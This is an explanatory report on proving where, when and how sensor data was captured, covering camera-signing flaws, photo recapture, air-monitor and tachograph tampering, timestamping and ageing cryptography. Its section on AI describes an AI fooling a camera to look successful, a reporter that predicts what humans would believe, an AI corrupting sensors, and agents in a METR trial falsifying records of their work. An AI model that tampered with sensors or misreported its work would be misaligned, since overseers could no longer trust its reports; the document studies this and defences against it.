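Updates help against known software flaws, since Google can refuse certificates to phones that lack recent patches, but not against flaws that only the attacker knows. Governments and phone-forensics companies collect such flaws, and Buchanan remarks that these are exactly the groups nobody wants forging signatures. With cameras, a photographer who intends to cheat will decline the update, so PetaPixel hoped that Nikon could disable signing on any Z6 III without the corrected firmware.

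### Revoking by photo, by device or by maker

Repairing a device does not invalidate the forgeries it has already signed. In Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, Horshack pointed out that pictures signed through the flaw would keep passing the check after a fix unless Nikon revoked the old certificates. Revoking a key, device or signed item means publicly declaring that it should no longer be trusted, and the main choice is how much to revoke at once.

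Nikon revoked all the credentials it had issued and e-mailed users that the ones on their pictures could no longer serve as proof of origin. Honest photographers lost their credentials along with the forger. The loss was tolerable because the service had run for only about a week. A maker that had to do the same after ten years might destroy the only proof attached to pictures of a great many real events.

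In the post that Tsai quotes, Apple describes a more selective system that can revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor. The second option relies on Apple's private record of which sensor took which picture. Google has no equivalent for the Pixel's single-use certificates because, according to Lynch and Hanna, not even Google can link a user's images to one another. Google could presumably revoke the certificate of a forgery that somebody has spotted, but this privacy protection, though worth having, would make it hard to find other forgeries from the same phone.

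Revocation also fails if verification tools don't check for it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that the available tools did not check by default, so Horshack's forgeries continued to pass. They failed once he forced the tools to check. Horshack requested a change to the default in one widely used tool, but Nikon had no power to make it. Nikon also could not remove the certificate from an offline camera. A Z6 III could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service.

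### A monitor compromised in June

Suppose a technician opens monitor 417 on 10 June and finds that someone has taken over its main board and can make the secure element sign any number. The university last inspected the monitor on 3 March and found nothing wrong. The monitor takes 1,440 readings a day. An outside service timestamps each day's signed readings at midnight, but the timestamping failed for ten days in February and nobody made up the missed timestamps later.

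| Readings dated | Number | Do the signatures still count? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 2 March, with a timestamp | 73,440 | Yes. The signatures existed before an inspection that found the monitor sound. |
| Ten days in February, without a timestamp | 14,400 | No, unless an outsider holds a copy from before 3 March. |
| 3 March to 9 June | 142,560 | In doubt. They need support from other evidence, such as neighbouring monitors. |
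| From 10 June | All | No. |

The dates on the readings from the February gap don't prove that they were made before the break-in, because the monitor wrote those dates itself. Whoever controlled the monitor in May could have produced a reading dated February with a valid signature. The outside timestamp rules this out. C2PA works on the same principle and lets an issuer revoke only some of a key's signatures, based on their timestamps.

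A different key design could have protected the February readings. In *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, Schneier (2011) recalled that a paper he co-wrote about fifteen years earlier proposed a hash chain to limit the damage from a stolen key. In a simple version, the device replaces its key every night with a hash of that key and erases the old one. Nobody can reverse the hash, so an intruder who steals the key in May cannot work out the keys used in February.

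The city will want to shorten the 99-day doubtful period. If the monitor attested to an unknown firmware version on 20 May, that is strong evidence that the intruder was in by then. Clean attestations throughout April are much weaker evidence that the monitor was still sound, since Buchanan's phones also attested cleanly. The city would do better to compare 417 with its neighbours week by week and look for when its readings began to diverge from theirs. The inspection of 3 March can set the start of the period only if it would have caught this kind of intrusion.

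Timestamps are still somewhat useful within the doubtful period. If an outside service stamped the readings for 14 April that same night, a forger must have invented them by then, before knowing that a court would ask about that date. For photographs, anyone relying on an early timestamp should also check that the signature covers the picture itself. In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, Buchanan (2026) signed and timestamped a picture of a lottery ticket hours before a draw, and edited in the winning numbers afterwards. The signature and timestamp stayed valid because Buchanan had left the whole file out of the signature. The C2PA standard lets signers leave out parts of a file because some file formats require it. None of the checking tools he could find flagged the omission. Buchanan proposes that the standard list, for each format, which parts a signer may leave out.

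All of this holds only if monitor 417 was once sound. If the weakness came from the factory, as with the old Canons and the Z6 III, there is no inspection date to rely on. ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010) quotes Katalov asking how anyone could know that others hadn't been forging pictures for years. Because nobody could know, Nikon was probably right to revoke everything in 2025.

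### Which attackers each design still deters

The Canon and Nikon systems of 2011 still stopped people who had a photo editor but couldn't take firmware apart. They offered little protection against anyone who could, because one successful attack compromised at least a whole camera model. A crude forgery was easier with the Z6 III, since it took only a second camera and a menu setting, but getting the Z6 III to sign a purely digital image was harder. Since the revocation, either forgery fools only people whose tools don't check for revocation.

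Commenters discussing Buchanan's post on Hacker News disagreed about how much the Pixel still deters malicious users. One guessed that the system would defeat 99.9% of them, since many people don't even bother to remove a visible AI watermark. Another replied that these users wouldn't need to root a phone themselves, because a website could sign their pictures on someone else's rooted phone. The reply seems right to me only if such services appear and last, but nothing in the design makes them difficult to run.

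 Compromising the phone is a one-off effort, and after that each forgery costs almost nothing.

Anonymity makes this worse because Pixel signatures don't identify the phone, so an attacker can use any compromised Pixel to forge a picture. The city's monitors have named keys, and an intruder who takes over monitor 417 can falsify only the air readings around one lamp post. To shift the citywide average much, the intruder would have to take over a large share of the 1,000 monitors or find a flaw common to all of them.

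Signing at the sensor deters the widest range of attackers, because full control of the phone's software is no longer enough to get fabricated data signed. Three weeks before Apple published its design, Buchanan suspected that Apple's control over its own hardware might make photographing a screen the easiest attack.

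## Guarding the sensor against staged scenes and manipulated inputs

An attacker can get a signed photo of a fake scene by photographing a screen with a phone that signs its images, without stealing a key or controlling the phone's software. The sensor accurately measures the light from the screen, and the phone signs the measurement. Similarly, an air monitor with cotton in its inlet, or a lorry's motion sensor with a magnet against it, accurately records a false input. The signatures on these records are valid because the data was not altered after it was measured.

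### Recapture attacks on cameras

In *Scoop*, Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a recapture attack. They edited a wallet out of a photograph, showed the edited picture on a television and photographed the television. The new photograph looked like an ordinary picture of the original scene. A forger can also fake only part of a picture, for example by photographing someone in front of a screen showing a famous square, so that the person seems to be in the square.

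The team tested whether people can spot recaptures by showing 16 photographs on a laptop to 43 people at their university. Eight were originals and eight were recaptures, made by photographing a large, high-quality television. The participants knew they were looking for recaptures but classified only 50.15% of the photographs correctly, about what they would have scored by guessing. Someone scrolling through the news with no reason to be suspicious would probably do no better.

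A forger has to stage each picture, so the attack suits one important image better than thousands of fakes for social media. But the only equipment it requires is a good television. Earlier detectors looked for moiré, the faint interference pattern that a screen's pixels leave in a photograph. These detectors work best on the screen models they were trained on, and a forger can switch to a newer screen, a projector or a print.

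### How Scoop finds a flat picture of a deep scene

Scoop compares two estimates of distance. The phone's time-of-flight sensor measures how far away each point is by emitting light and detecting its return, while a neural network estimates the distances from the colour photograph alone. The two estimates match for a real scene, whether it is a street with depth or a flat wall. If the camera is pointing at a television that shows a street, the sensor measures a flat surface but the network estimates the depth of a street.

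The two maps are too different to compare point by point. The sensor's map is coarse and noisy, and the network is better at estimating the shape of a single object than distances across a whole scene. Scoop therefore divides the sensor's map into continuous surfaces and looks at the same pixels in the network's map. A surface passes if the network also finds a single surface there, or if one surface covers nearly all of the area (90%, for example). Otherwise, Scoop tries to shift and rotate one set of points to fit the other. It highlights in red any surface that still doesn't match.

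The viewer then has to decide what the highlighting means. A fan's close-up of a television showing a football match is a recapture, and it may mislead people about where the fan was, but it isn't necessarily a forgery.

The test set contained 78 recaptures and 44 ordinary scenes, each recorded as a photo and a ten-second video on two phones. The recaptures used three televisions of 65 to 85 inches, a projector and several life-size cardboard cutouts of people.

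| Phone and depth sensor | Recaptures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 14 Pro, full depth resolution | 94.81% | 0.02% as printed, probably about 2.2% |
| iPhone 14 Pro, reduced depth resolution | 90.91% | 17.78% |
| Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus | 74.03% | 17.78% |

The printed false-alarm rate of 0.02% can't be right, because one false alarm among 44 scenes is more than 2%. The other percentages fit 77 recaptures and 45 ordinary scenes, so the iPhone probably raised one false alarm in 45, or 2.2%. If a newsroom received 10,000 pictures, ten of them recaptures, Scoop would catch nine or ten of the recaptures at either rate. It would also flag two ordinary pictures at 0.02%, but about 220 at 2.2%.

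Reducing the iPhone's depth resolution to roughly the Samsung's raised its false alarm rate to the Samsung's, but the iPhone still detected far more recaptures than the Samsung did. Low resolution may therefore explain the Samsung's false alarms but not most of its misses. Liu and colleagues attribute the Samsung's weaker results partly to its type of sensor, which is more prone to errors from reflections, and partly to poorer calibration. The full-resolution analysis was also slow, averaging 69 seconds per photo on a server processor, and the depth map increased the file size by about 27%.

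Scoop cannot detect an altered contract shown on a screen, because a real contract is flat too. This is a serious gap, since someone might want to forge a document for a court. A detailed life-size model would also pass, because its measured shape matches its apparent shape. The phones' depth sensors reach only about eight metres, so a very large screen further away is out of range. Scoop would also miss a robbery staged by actors in a real street, because every distance in the picture is correct.

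Sony already sells a check of this kind in its *Camera Authenticity Solution*, and advertises that it can confirm that a camera captured a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a screen. The camera records the information needed for the check during the shot, and the photographer can later share a verification report through a link. As of December 2026, the service covered still images but not video. Scoop can process video frame by frame, but its developers call this support preliminary and warn that a forger could move the camera and the screen to create an illusion of movement.

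Sony's description of the feature gives no error rates, so a newsroom can't use it to tell whether Sony's check is better than Scoop. Sony does say that its report verifies only how someone made a photo, not whether the story told about it is true.

### Cotton and water at air-quality stations

Once Chinese air-quality stations began reporting automatically, local officials could no longer write down a lower pollution reading. In Xi'an, some officials obstructed the stations' air intakes instead.

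The station in the Chang'an district sent its readings every hour to a national centre, which published them live. On 4 February 2016, the station moved to a university roof. According to a case summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, an official named Li used the move to get the station's key and memorise the password to its monitors. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) identifies him as Li Sen, the head of the district's monitoring unit. He and three subordinates tampered with the equipment 28 times in February and early March, mostly by stuffing cotton into the samplers. Li told the court that his superior had ordered him to do whatever it took to lower the readings.

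Comparison with neighbouring stations exposed the tampering. Between 7 and 10 p.m. on 5 March, Chang'an's PM10 reading fell from 361 to 213 micrograms per cubic metre, while the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361. Chang'an went from 14% above that average to 41% below it. The national centre noticed the low figures in an audit that day. Two of the subordinates later deleted surveillance footage, but the centre already had the readings.

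In Yanliang, another district of Xi'an, an official carried two samplers out of the security cameras' view and then put cotton balls in the samplers. Two days later the station recorded about 15 micrograms of PM2.5 (particles up to 2.5 micrometres across), while other sites in the district recorded more than four times as much. In June 2017 courts sentenced seven people from the two districts to between 15 and 22 months in prison. The charge in Chang'an was disrupting a computer system. Nobody there had needed to alter any software, but the court reasoned that the sampler was an integral part of the system.

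A larger and much longer scheme took place in the city of Linfen. Zou (2018), in *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation*, reports more than 100 acts of tampering at six stations in the year from April 2017. The head of the city's environmental protection bureau had asked an official to find ways to "beautify" the data. The people who did the tampering were promised 3,000 yuan a month and given masks, hats, helmets and gloves to hide their identities, so they evidently visited the stations in person.

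The national centre reported Linfen's abnormal data in March 2018. On 30 May a court sentenced five people to between six months and two years in prison, and 11 others to shorter terms in a detention house. China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data* adds that the ministry summoned the head of the city and ordered the local government to correct the problem by the end of September. Linfen's tampering was detected after nearly a year, compared with about a month for Chang'an's, possibly because interference at six stations leaves fewer nearby stations with reliable data for comparison.

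Water is harder to guard against than cotton because nobody has to touch the station to use it. Caixin's *What Bad Air?* (2018) describes officials in Hunan province using mist cannons, which blow a fine spray into the air, near monitoring sites. Peng Yingdeng, an expert at a state research centre, said this could significantly distort the readings. Caixin's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018) reports that after a similar incident at an industrial park in Xinyu, officials there received warnings and demerit points, and the driver of the water truck lost their job.

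### Magnets on lorry gearboxes

A tachograph records a lorry's speed and its driver's working hours, so inspectors can check whether the driver has rested. A sensor at the gearbox sends electrical pulses as the drive shaft turns, and a unit in the cab counts them.

Drivers used to interfere with the cable between the tachograph's sensor and its cab unit. English police found a device, disguised as a voltage regulator, that a driver could operate with a key fob. One press reduced the indicated speed by 10%, a second by 20%, and a third to zero. Digital tachographs, which became mandatory in new European lorries in 2006, were supposed to stop this. ISO's *Road vehicles — Tachograph systems* (2004), the international standard for the connection, specifies an encrypted data link for the sensor to prevent manipulation. The sensor and cab unit also pair. A new cab unit accepts the first sensor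 that sends it a secret key and rejects any other until a workshop resets the unit.

Encryption protects the pulses only after the sensor has produced them. A strong magnet placed against the sensor can stop it from registering that the shaft is turning. The sensor then reports to the cab unit, over a properly encrypted link, that the lorry is standing still.

In his talk *Does Bob Go to Jail?*, the security researcher Ross Anderson (2007) describes a more elaborate attack as the "latest hack". The driver unscrews the sensor and puts it in a "bogus gearbox", a box of electromagnets that imitates the real one. A second sensor on the real gearbox controls the box, which can reproduce all the pulses or leave some out.

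A simple magnet remains a popular way to interfere with a tachograph's sensor. On 29 January 2009, British police and vehicle examiners stopped a lorry travelling at 80 miles an hour in Cornwall. The driver reached suspiciously towards the gearbox, where the examiners found he had been using a magnet. The magnet had disabled both the tachograph and the speed limiter because they rely on the same sensor. He went to prison for four months, according to Commercial Motor's *Hungarian HGV driver jailed for tacho offences* (2009).

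trans.info's *Lorry ‘rested’ while driving* describes a Spanish case with a useful test. Officers saw a lorry moving and then found that its tachograph had recorded the driver as resting. They discovered a magnet near the gearbox and sent the lorry to a technical centre. With the magnet in place, the tachograph recorded rest while the lorry moved, and without it the tachograph worked normally. This connected the false record to its physical cause, which the police could not have done by checking signatures. Spanish police were still making arrests over falsified tachograph records in November 2026, as The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026) reports.

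Most tachograph fraud used to be even simpler. In figures Anderson presented, procedural tricks made up 68% of drivers' offences and 71% of operators'. In the most common trick, two drivers met halfway, swapped lorries and each drove home. Their records falsely suggested that each had rested overnight away from home, even though every recorded speed could be correct.

### False signals by sound, light or radio

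A sensor converts a physical input into a voltage, and often something other than the intended input can produce the same voltage. A phone's accelerometer contains a tiny weight on springs and measures acceleration by how far the weight moves. Sound at the right pitch also moves the weight. If the chip's filters don't remove this vibration, it appears in the readings as acceleration.

Timothy Trippel and colleagues measured the effect in a 2017 paper, *WALNUT*, by playing sound at 20 models of accelerometer from five manufacturers. They could bias the readings of 75% of the models and make 65% output a signal of their choosing. With a five-dollar speaker, they made a fitness tracker count thousands of steps that nobody had taken. If the tracker had signed that count, the signature would have been valid.

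A laser whose brightness varies in the pattern of speech can make a microphone register words in a silent room. Radio waves can induce false voltages in the wire between a sensor and the chip that digitises its signal.

Satellite positioning is especially vulnerable because the receiver relies on faint radio signals from far away. An attacker can record the signals at one place and rebroadcast them at another, so that a receiver at the second place reports the first as its location. Liu and colleagues point out that low-cost tools can forge these signals and that satellite positioning doesn't work indoors. A signed location is therefore weak evidence that a photograph isn't a recapture.

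### What each defence can and cannot catch

A sealed housing keeps people away from the wiring, and a good one shows damage if somebody opens it. But Li Sen had the key to the station in Chang'an, and tachograph fitters took bribes to wind the sealing wire the wrong way, so it loosened instead of breaking when someone unscrewed the sensor. Even a properly fitted seal can't close off the input, because Monitor 417 has to let in air and a camera has to let in light. After the scandal, Linfen banned everyone except staff from coming within 20 metres of its stations. That might stop a stranger from blocking an inlet with cotton, but staff can still get close, and a mist cannon may reach the station from more than 20 metres away.

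A second sensor works best when it measures a different physical quantity from the first. Two particle counters on the same inlet would both be wrong if somebody blocked it with cotton or sprayed mist into it. A cheap airflow sensor would show that the cotton was slowing the air, and a humidity sensor would detect the mist. But the airflow sensor would miss the mist, and the humidity sensor would also respond to rain.

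*Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009) applied this idea to lorries by requiring new tachographs, from October 2012, to check the gearbox sensor against an independent source of motion. If the gearbox sensor reported zero speed while the other source indicated movement for more than a minute, the tachograph's cab unit had to record a conflict. The gearbox sensor also had to be immune to magnets or react to them in a way that made the cab unit record a fault. The rule had two large gaps. Lorries with working older tachographs could keep them, and a check on disagreements between two non-zero speeds was optional, so new tachographs didn't have to flag a device that reduced every speed reading by 10%.

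Later rules made satellite positioning the main second source of motion data. But a tachograph does not record a motion conflict when it has no satellite signal, and it records the loss of position as a separate event only after more than three hours of driving. A driver with a jammer could therefore disable the comparison for a large part of a working day.

Unpredictable challenges catch people who prepared the false input in advance. Some face-recognition systems ask the user to perform randomly chosen movements, which a printed photograph cannot do. A newsroom could ask a source to film the scene again while walking to the left, or while holding up a particular word written on paper. This method works only if the scene is still there and the source can be reached. It also gets weaker as software gets faster, because a forger may be able to generate the requested picture and show it on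 a screen within seconds.

The city could test its monitors by releasing a known quantity of particles at the mouth of the inlet, at times that only the university knows. Cotton deeper in the inlet would make the reading too low. The test would not detect water sprayed into the surrounding air between tests, and anyone who learned the schedule could remove the cotton beforehand.

Plausibility checks compare a reading with its neighbours, the weather or the monitor's own past. They caught both Xi'an districts and Linfen and need no new hardware, so the city should probably start with them. But real air is uneven, so accurate readings can differ between neighbouring monitors. If the city compares each of its 1,000 monitors with its neighbours once an hour, it makes 24,000 comparisons a day. If the test wrongly flags one in 1,000, somebody has to investigate 24 false alarms a day. If the city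 loosens the test to reduce that workload, an official who lowers every reading by 10% may never trigger it. Comparing neighbours also fails if somebody lowers all their readings together, which is why the satellite comparisons of Chinese air data were valuable.

### When an AI system can control what the sensors show

Like the officials in Xi'an, the national centre understood the monitors, and it could tell when a reading made no sense. AI safety researchers have considered a harder case, in which the system tampering with the sensors understands them much better than the people who rely on them do.

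In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People judge its work through a camera. If they train it to produce outcomes that look good on camera, it may learn to keep the diamond safe, or it may learn to place a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, which is a recapture attack. The AI presumably has information about what really happened, and the problem is how to get it to report this truthfully.

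The obvious method is to add a "reporter" that answers questions about the vault and train it on cases where people know the answer. But two different reporters would do equally well in that training. One translates the AI's internal information about the vault into answers. The other, which the researchers call a human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the camera. Their answers differ only when the camera images are misleading, and in those cases people don't have a correct answer to train on.

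Several people suggested using more sensors, and Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how each of their ideas could fail. The simplest idea is to hold some sensors out. The AI learns to predict the readings of one set, and people label the training cases with the help of a second set that it was never asked to predict. The counterexample is a human simulator that works out where the extra sensors are, predicts their readings too, and gives the answer a person would infer from all of them.

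A second proposal trains a model to predict what any described sensor would show, so that people can ask about hundreds of sensors without building them. However, every sensor described in training existed. If the model can detect that a particular sensor doesn't exist, it may infer from the question that something odd is going on, and its answer could be useless. Even a sensible answer might not help, because if the AI would have found and corrupted any sensor in the room, the correct prediction is the corrupted reading.

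People could also run new experiments, such as building an X-ray machine to look inside the vault, but the AI might have tampered with the instruments they need. And if people let an AI design the test, it could propose one that creates false signs of tampering in a sound vault. A possible remedy is to assume that exposing existing tampering takes fewer steps than faking the signs of it, and to treat a vault as suspicious only if a short series of steps makes something look wrong.

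The post answers this with an example in which tampering that takes N steps to expose takes 10N + 100 steps to carry out. Simple tampering of 200 steps takes only 10 steps to expose, so the test works. But tampering of 3,100 steps takes 300 to expose, which is more than the 200 needed to fake the evidence in a sound vault, so the most thoroughly corrupted vault would pass the test.

The last proposal relies on near misses. A small change to a successful deception might produce an obvious one, such as a camera showing something physically impossible, and people could learn to recognise what the two have in common. The proposal fails if an AI publishes a hash of its next 50,000 actions and builds a device that cuts the AI's power if it departs from them. Any small change then stops the AI, so there are no near misses to study.

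These are arguments about what could happen, and the Alignment Research Center says it has not tried to estimate how likely the failures are. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a method, which is reasonable for a system much more capable than its overseers but far too strict for the city. Held-out sensors would be a good defence against local officials, who cannot predict the readings of monitors they don't know about.

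In 2023 a group of AI safety researchers tested whether existing methods could detect tampering in simpler cases. They built four datasets, each with several measurements meant to show whether some outcome had occurred. In one, short programs changed a list called "vault", and three measurements checked whether it contained a diamond. Some programs removed the diamond and altered the checks so that all three still came out positive. The researchers trained language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements, then tried to turn these models into tampering detectors.

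The method that worked best on most of the datasets used failed tampering. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, their pictures disagree. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell trusted examples from examples whose measurements disagreed. They then applied it to examples whose measurements all agreed, hoping that successful tampering would produce internal activity similar to that of failed tampering.

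It often did, but not reliably. On one dataset the probe performed worse than the simplest methods, and on most it fell well short of a detector trained on the true answers. The programs were ready-made examples, not attempts by an AI to deceive anyone. The method also relies on signs that somebody tried to tamper, so it may not distinguish an AI that corrupts the sensors from one that protects them against an intruder.

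The agents that METR investigated in 2026 falsified records of their own work. In their "SPOOFTEST" trial, the output didn't match the command, which is the kind of contradiction the probe relies on. If an agent had also faked the expected output, it would have left no such contradiction.

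## Fixing the time of a record and keeping its proof valid for decades

If monitor 417 signs "12:31, 18.4", nobody can change the time afterwards unnoticed, but the time came from the monitor's own clock, which may be wrong. A cheap quartz clock that runs 20 parts per million fast gains about ten minutes a year. Some clocks restart at a default date when the battery fails, and anyone who controls the device can set its clock to any time. A reader who doubts the clock needs an earliest and a latest possible time from another source.

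### An earliest and a latest time

If a record contains a value that nobody could have known earlier, the record was finished after that value appeared. Kidnappers photograph a hostage with the day's newspaper for this reason. A device can include a value from a public source of random numbers, such as NIST's Randomness Beacon, which publishes 512 new random bits every minute.

The latest time comes from a trusted timestamp, which an outside service makes by signing the record's hash together with the current time.

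The earliest time a record could have been made is easier to get wrong. A forger can add today's random number to last year's photograph and sign both, making the old photograph look new. To prevent this, the device has to bind the number to the measurement at the moment of capture, in hardware that rejects old measurements.

Apple's reference images have both an earliest and a latest possible capture time. According to Apple's post, the phone requests a signed token from Apple's timestamp service every 15 minutes on average worldwide and keeps the newest one. After taking a picture, the phone requests another token, and the digital negative includes both, signed with the sensor data.

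Suppose a phone receives a token at 14:00, its owner photographs a road accident at 14:09, and a second token arrives five seconds later. The two tokens place the photograph between 14:00:00 and 14:09:05. If tokens arrived exactly every 15 minutes, the first one would be, on average, seven and a half minutes old when a picture was taken.

Poor reception widens the window at both ends. If the last token arrived at 08:00 and the phone next connects at 21:30, the window is thirteen and a half hours long. An owner can also widen it deliberately by switching on flight mode, but the true time still falls inside it, because the owner can only keep an older first token or obtain a later second one. A wide window is a reason to look for other evidence of the time, such as shadows, but is not in itself a sign of forgery.

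The window covers the moment the sensor measured the light, so a new photo of an old picture on a screen gets a new window. Both tokens come from Apple, so the reader has to trust Apple's clock and timestamp key.

The city's midnight timestamps show that a reading from 12:31 existed by midnight, but they set no earliest time for it. If each monitor added the beacon's noon value to its readings, the reading would have to date from between noon and midnight. Hourly beacon values and hourly timestamps would narrow that to between 12:00 and 13:00.

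### Whom a timestamp asks the reader to trust

Many commercial timestamping services follow RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001. The customer sends only a hash of the record, so the service never sees the record itself. The service returns a token containing the hash, the time and a serial number, signed with a key that it uses only for timestamps. Anyone with the service's certificate can check the token without contacting the service, but they have to trust the service to run an accurate clock, guard its key and be honest. A corrupt employee could set the clock back and issue a backdated token that looks the same as a genuine one.

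*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, 1991) describes two schemes for preventing backdating. In one, a service issues a token for each document, and each token includes a hash linking it to the previous token, which usually belongs to another customer. To backdate a contract to March, the service would have to insert a token between two that other customers have held since March, but the later of these already contains a hash of the earlier. The other scheme needs no central service. A random number generator seeded with the document's hash selects which other users must sign it, so a forger cannot choose signers who would cooperate.

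To check the order of two tokens in a simple chain, a verifier must follow every link between them. *SoK*, Meyer's survey of such schemes, describes two improvements. A service can collect many records under one hash and link only those hashes, or it can add extra links that work as shortcuts. With the best shortcuts, the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the chain's length, so a check across a million tokens takes a few dozen steps.

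A service could still rewrite the whole chain if every customer has lost their tokens or is part of the fraud. Publishing the chain's latest hash prevents this. In 1995 Surety, a company founded by Haber and Stornetta, began printing a weekly hash in the classified notices of *The New York Times*. A forger would have to replace copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world, so the reader has to trust only that some of those copies survive. However, a weekly notice proves only that a record existed by the publication date, which may be days after the event.

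A public blockchain can date a record by publishing its hash in a block. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, each containing the hash of the previous block, and one hash placed in a block can cover millions of records. The times are less precise than the ten-minute interval because the miners (operators whose computers compete to add blocks) write them, and the rules allow them to be up to about two hours ahead. The reader has to trust that nobody has enough computing power to redo the old blocks and that somebody will keep copies of the chain, but doesn't have to trust any one company.

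Meyer is sarcastic about the idea that a blockchain solves what simpler schemes cannot. Meyer argues that an adversary who can permanently stop readers from comparing what they see could also keep each group on its own version of the chain. This objection is strong against a blockchain that takes little computing power to extend, but weaker against Bitcoin, because a reader cut off from the real network would see new blocks arriving far too slowly unless the adversary also had enormous computing power.

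The city could sensibly combine the methods. An RFC 3161 service would stamp the readings every hour, and a newspaper or blockchain would carry one hash a day covering all the tokens. A corrupt employee at the service could then backdate a reading by at most about a day.

### Signed satellite signals and location

Location is harder to prove than time. Galileo, the European satellite-navigation system, has a service called OSNMA that authenticates its navigation messages. A satellite broadcasts its data with a short code computed from a secret key, and the system reveals the key about 30 seconds later. The receiver, which has stored the data, then uses the key to check the code. Someone who forges a message before the key is revealed cannot compute a valid code.

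OSNMA does not authenticate signals' arrival times, which a receiver uses to work out its position, so an attacker can still rebroadcast genuine signals in another place.

Once an OSNMA key is public, anyone can compute valid codes for invented messages. An archived file of OSNMA data is therefore poor evidence a year later unless an outside service timestamped it within about half a minute, before the key was published. For a monitor that never moves, the university's certificate naming its lamp post is better evidence of location.

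### What happened to 1024-bit RSA

A signature that is convincing today may not be in 30 years. The signer's certificate expires, often within a few years, and the issuer may then stop publishing whether anyone stole the key. Mathematicians also find better attacks, and computers get faster. Once forging a signature becomes practical, a forger can sign a new document and give it an old date.

RSA, a signature method from the 1970s, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers multiplied to make the public key. Keys of 1,024 bits were once standard. On 6 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human cryptographers, had found two weaknesses in these keys, and published a technical paper on each. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) names Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé as the outside experts.

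Many systems add fixed data, called padding, to a message before signing it. The padding no longer makes forgery harder if an attacker can submit chosen data to the signing device and controls about half of the padded block. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press article, gives the threshold as 65 of 128 bytes. AI agents tested a forgery in simulation, using a key from an earlier academic experiment. It took 391 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), compared with 1,380 in the earlier experiment, mostly because of better code rather than a new attack. Finding the key's prime factors would take 500,000 to a million core-years.

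The forger also has to send the signing device about four billion requests before choosing what to forge. This requirement protects old archives from the attack, as long as the device that held the key no longer exists. Flooding a timestamping service with hashes shouldn't work either, because the service hashes its own token before signing. Antipov notes that the attack doesn't apply when the signer does the hashing. An insider who can send raw blocks to the service's signing hardware would be more dangerous.

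The other weakness matters more for archives because the attacker needs only the public key. The agents found a way to share most of the work of factoring many keys, which cuts the computation for each additional key by a factor of about 30. Published accounts differ on whether the comparison is with attacking keys one at a time or with earlier bulk methods. If it is with attacking them one at a time, each additional key would take roughly 17,000 to 33,000 core-years, or three to six weeks on the 300,000 cores that DeepMind used at its peak. Nobody has run this method yet, and the shared preparation takes about as much computation as breaking one key, but a state could plausibly have the resources for it.

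NIST has long prohibited new signatures with 1024-bit keys but still allows people to verify old ones. After these results, a reader should accept an old signature only if outside evidence shows that it existed when forging it was still infeasible. Neither paper found a practical attack on keys of 2,048 bits or more. But Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, describes how quickly smaller keys are becoming breakable. In September, Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number in ten days with software that Claude helped adapt.

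### Doubts about elliptic curves

Phones and cameras now mostly sign with elliptic curves, which allow much shorter keys than RSA. P-256 is a very common choice. On 2 December 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

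The agencies did not name the algorithms, so outsiders looked for clues in guidance that the National Security Agency (NSA) published the same day. The guidance asks operators to check for several methods, including elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same choices would appear even without a new attack.

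Judging by the list alone, Hurst's caution seems right. However, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) relays a remark by Schneier that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. The remark came with a warning that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. The claim is second-hand and its source is anonymous, but it supports Valsorda's reading.

If P-256 fails, a P-256 signature that first turns up in 2035 will prove very little. A signature covered by a hash in a 2026 newspaper will still be good evidence, provided nobody could forge such signatures in 2026. That condition is hard to check because the first people to find an attack may keep it secret. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses.

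### Renewing a timestamp before it fails

An archive can keep an old signature useful by timestamping it again while the old methods are still sound. Suppose monitor 417 signs a reading with P-256 in 2026, a service timestamps it the same day using a 2,048-bit RSA key, and RSA-2048 fails in 2034. In 2030, while RSA-2048 is still sound, the archive bundles the reading, its signature, the certificates and the 2026 timestamp token, and gets a new timestamp on the bundle from a service that uses a newer method.

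Someone checking the reading in 2056 starts with the newest timestamp. It shows that the 2026 token existed by 2030, when nobody could yet forge one. So the token is genuine and shows that the monitor's signature existed in 2026. If the archive had waited until 2036, the new timestamp would show only that the token existed by 2036, when a forger could have made it. The archive also has to keep the certificates and records of revoked keys from each period, since the companies that issued them may be gone by 2056.

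Renewal takes little work while the hash function is sound. Thirty years of midnight timestamps come to about 10,950 tokens, and one new timestamp on a hash covering all of them renews the whole set. If the hash function is failing, the archive has to reread every original record and compute a new hash from it, because an old hash would no longer tie the timestamp to one particular set of data. The Evidence Record Syntax, an internet standard from 2007, describes both kinds of renewal.

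### Why hashes last longer

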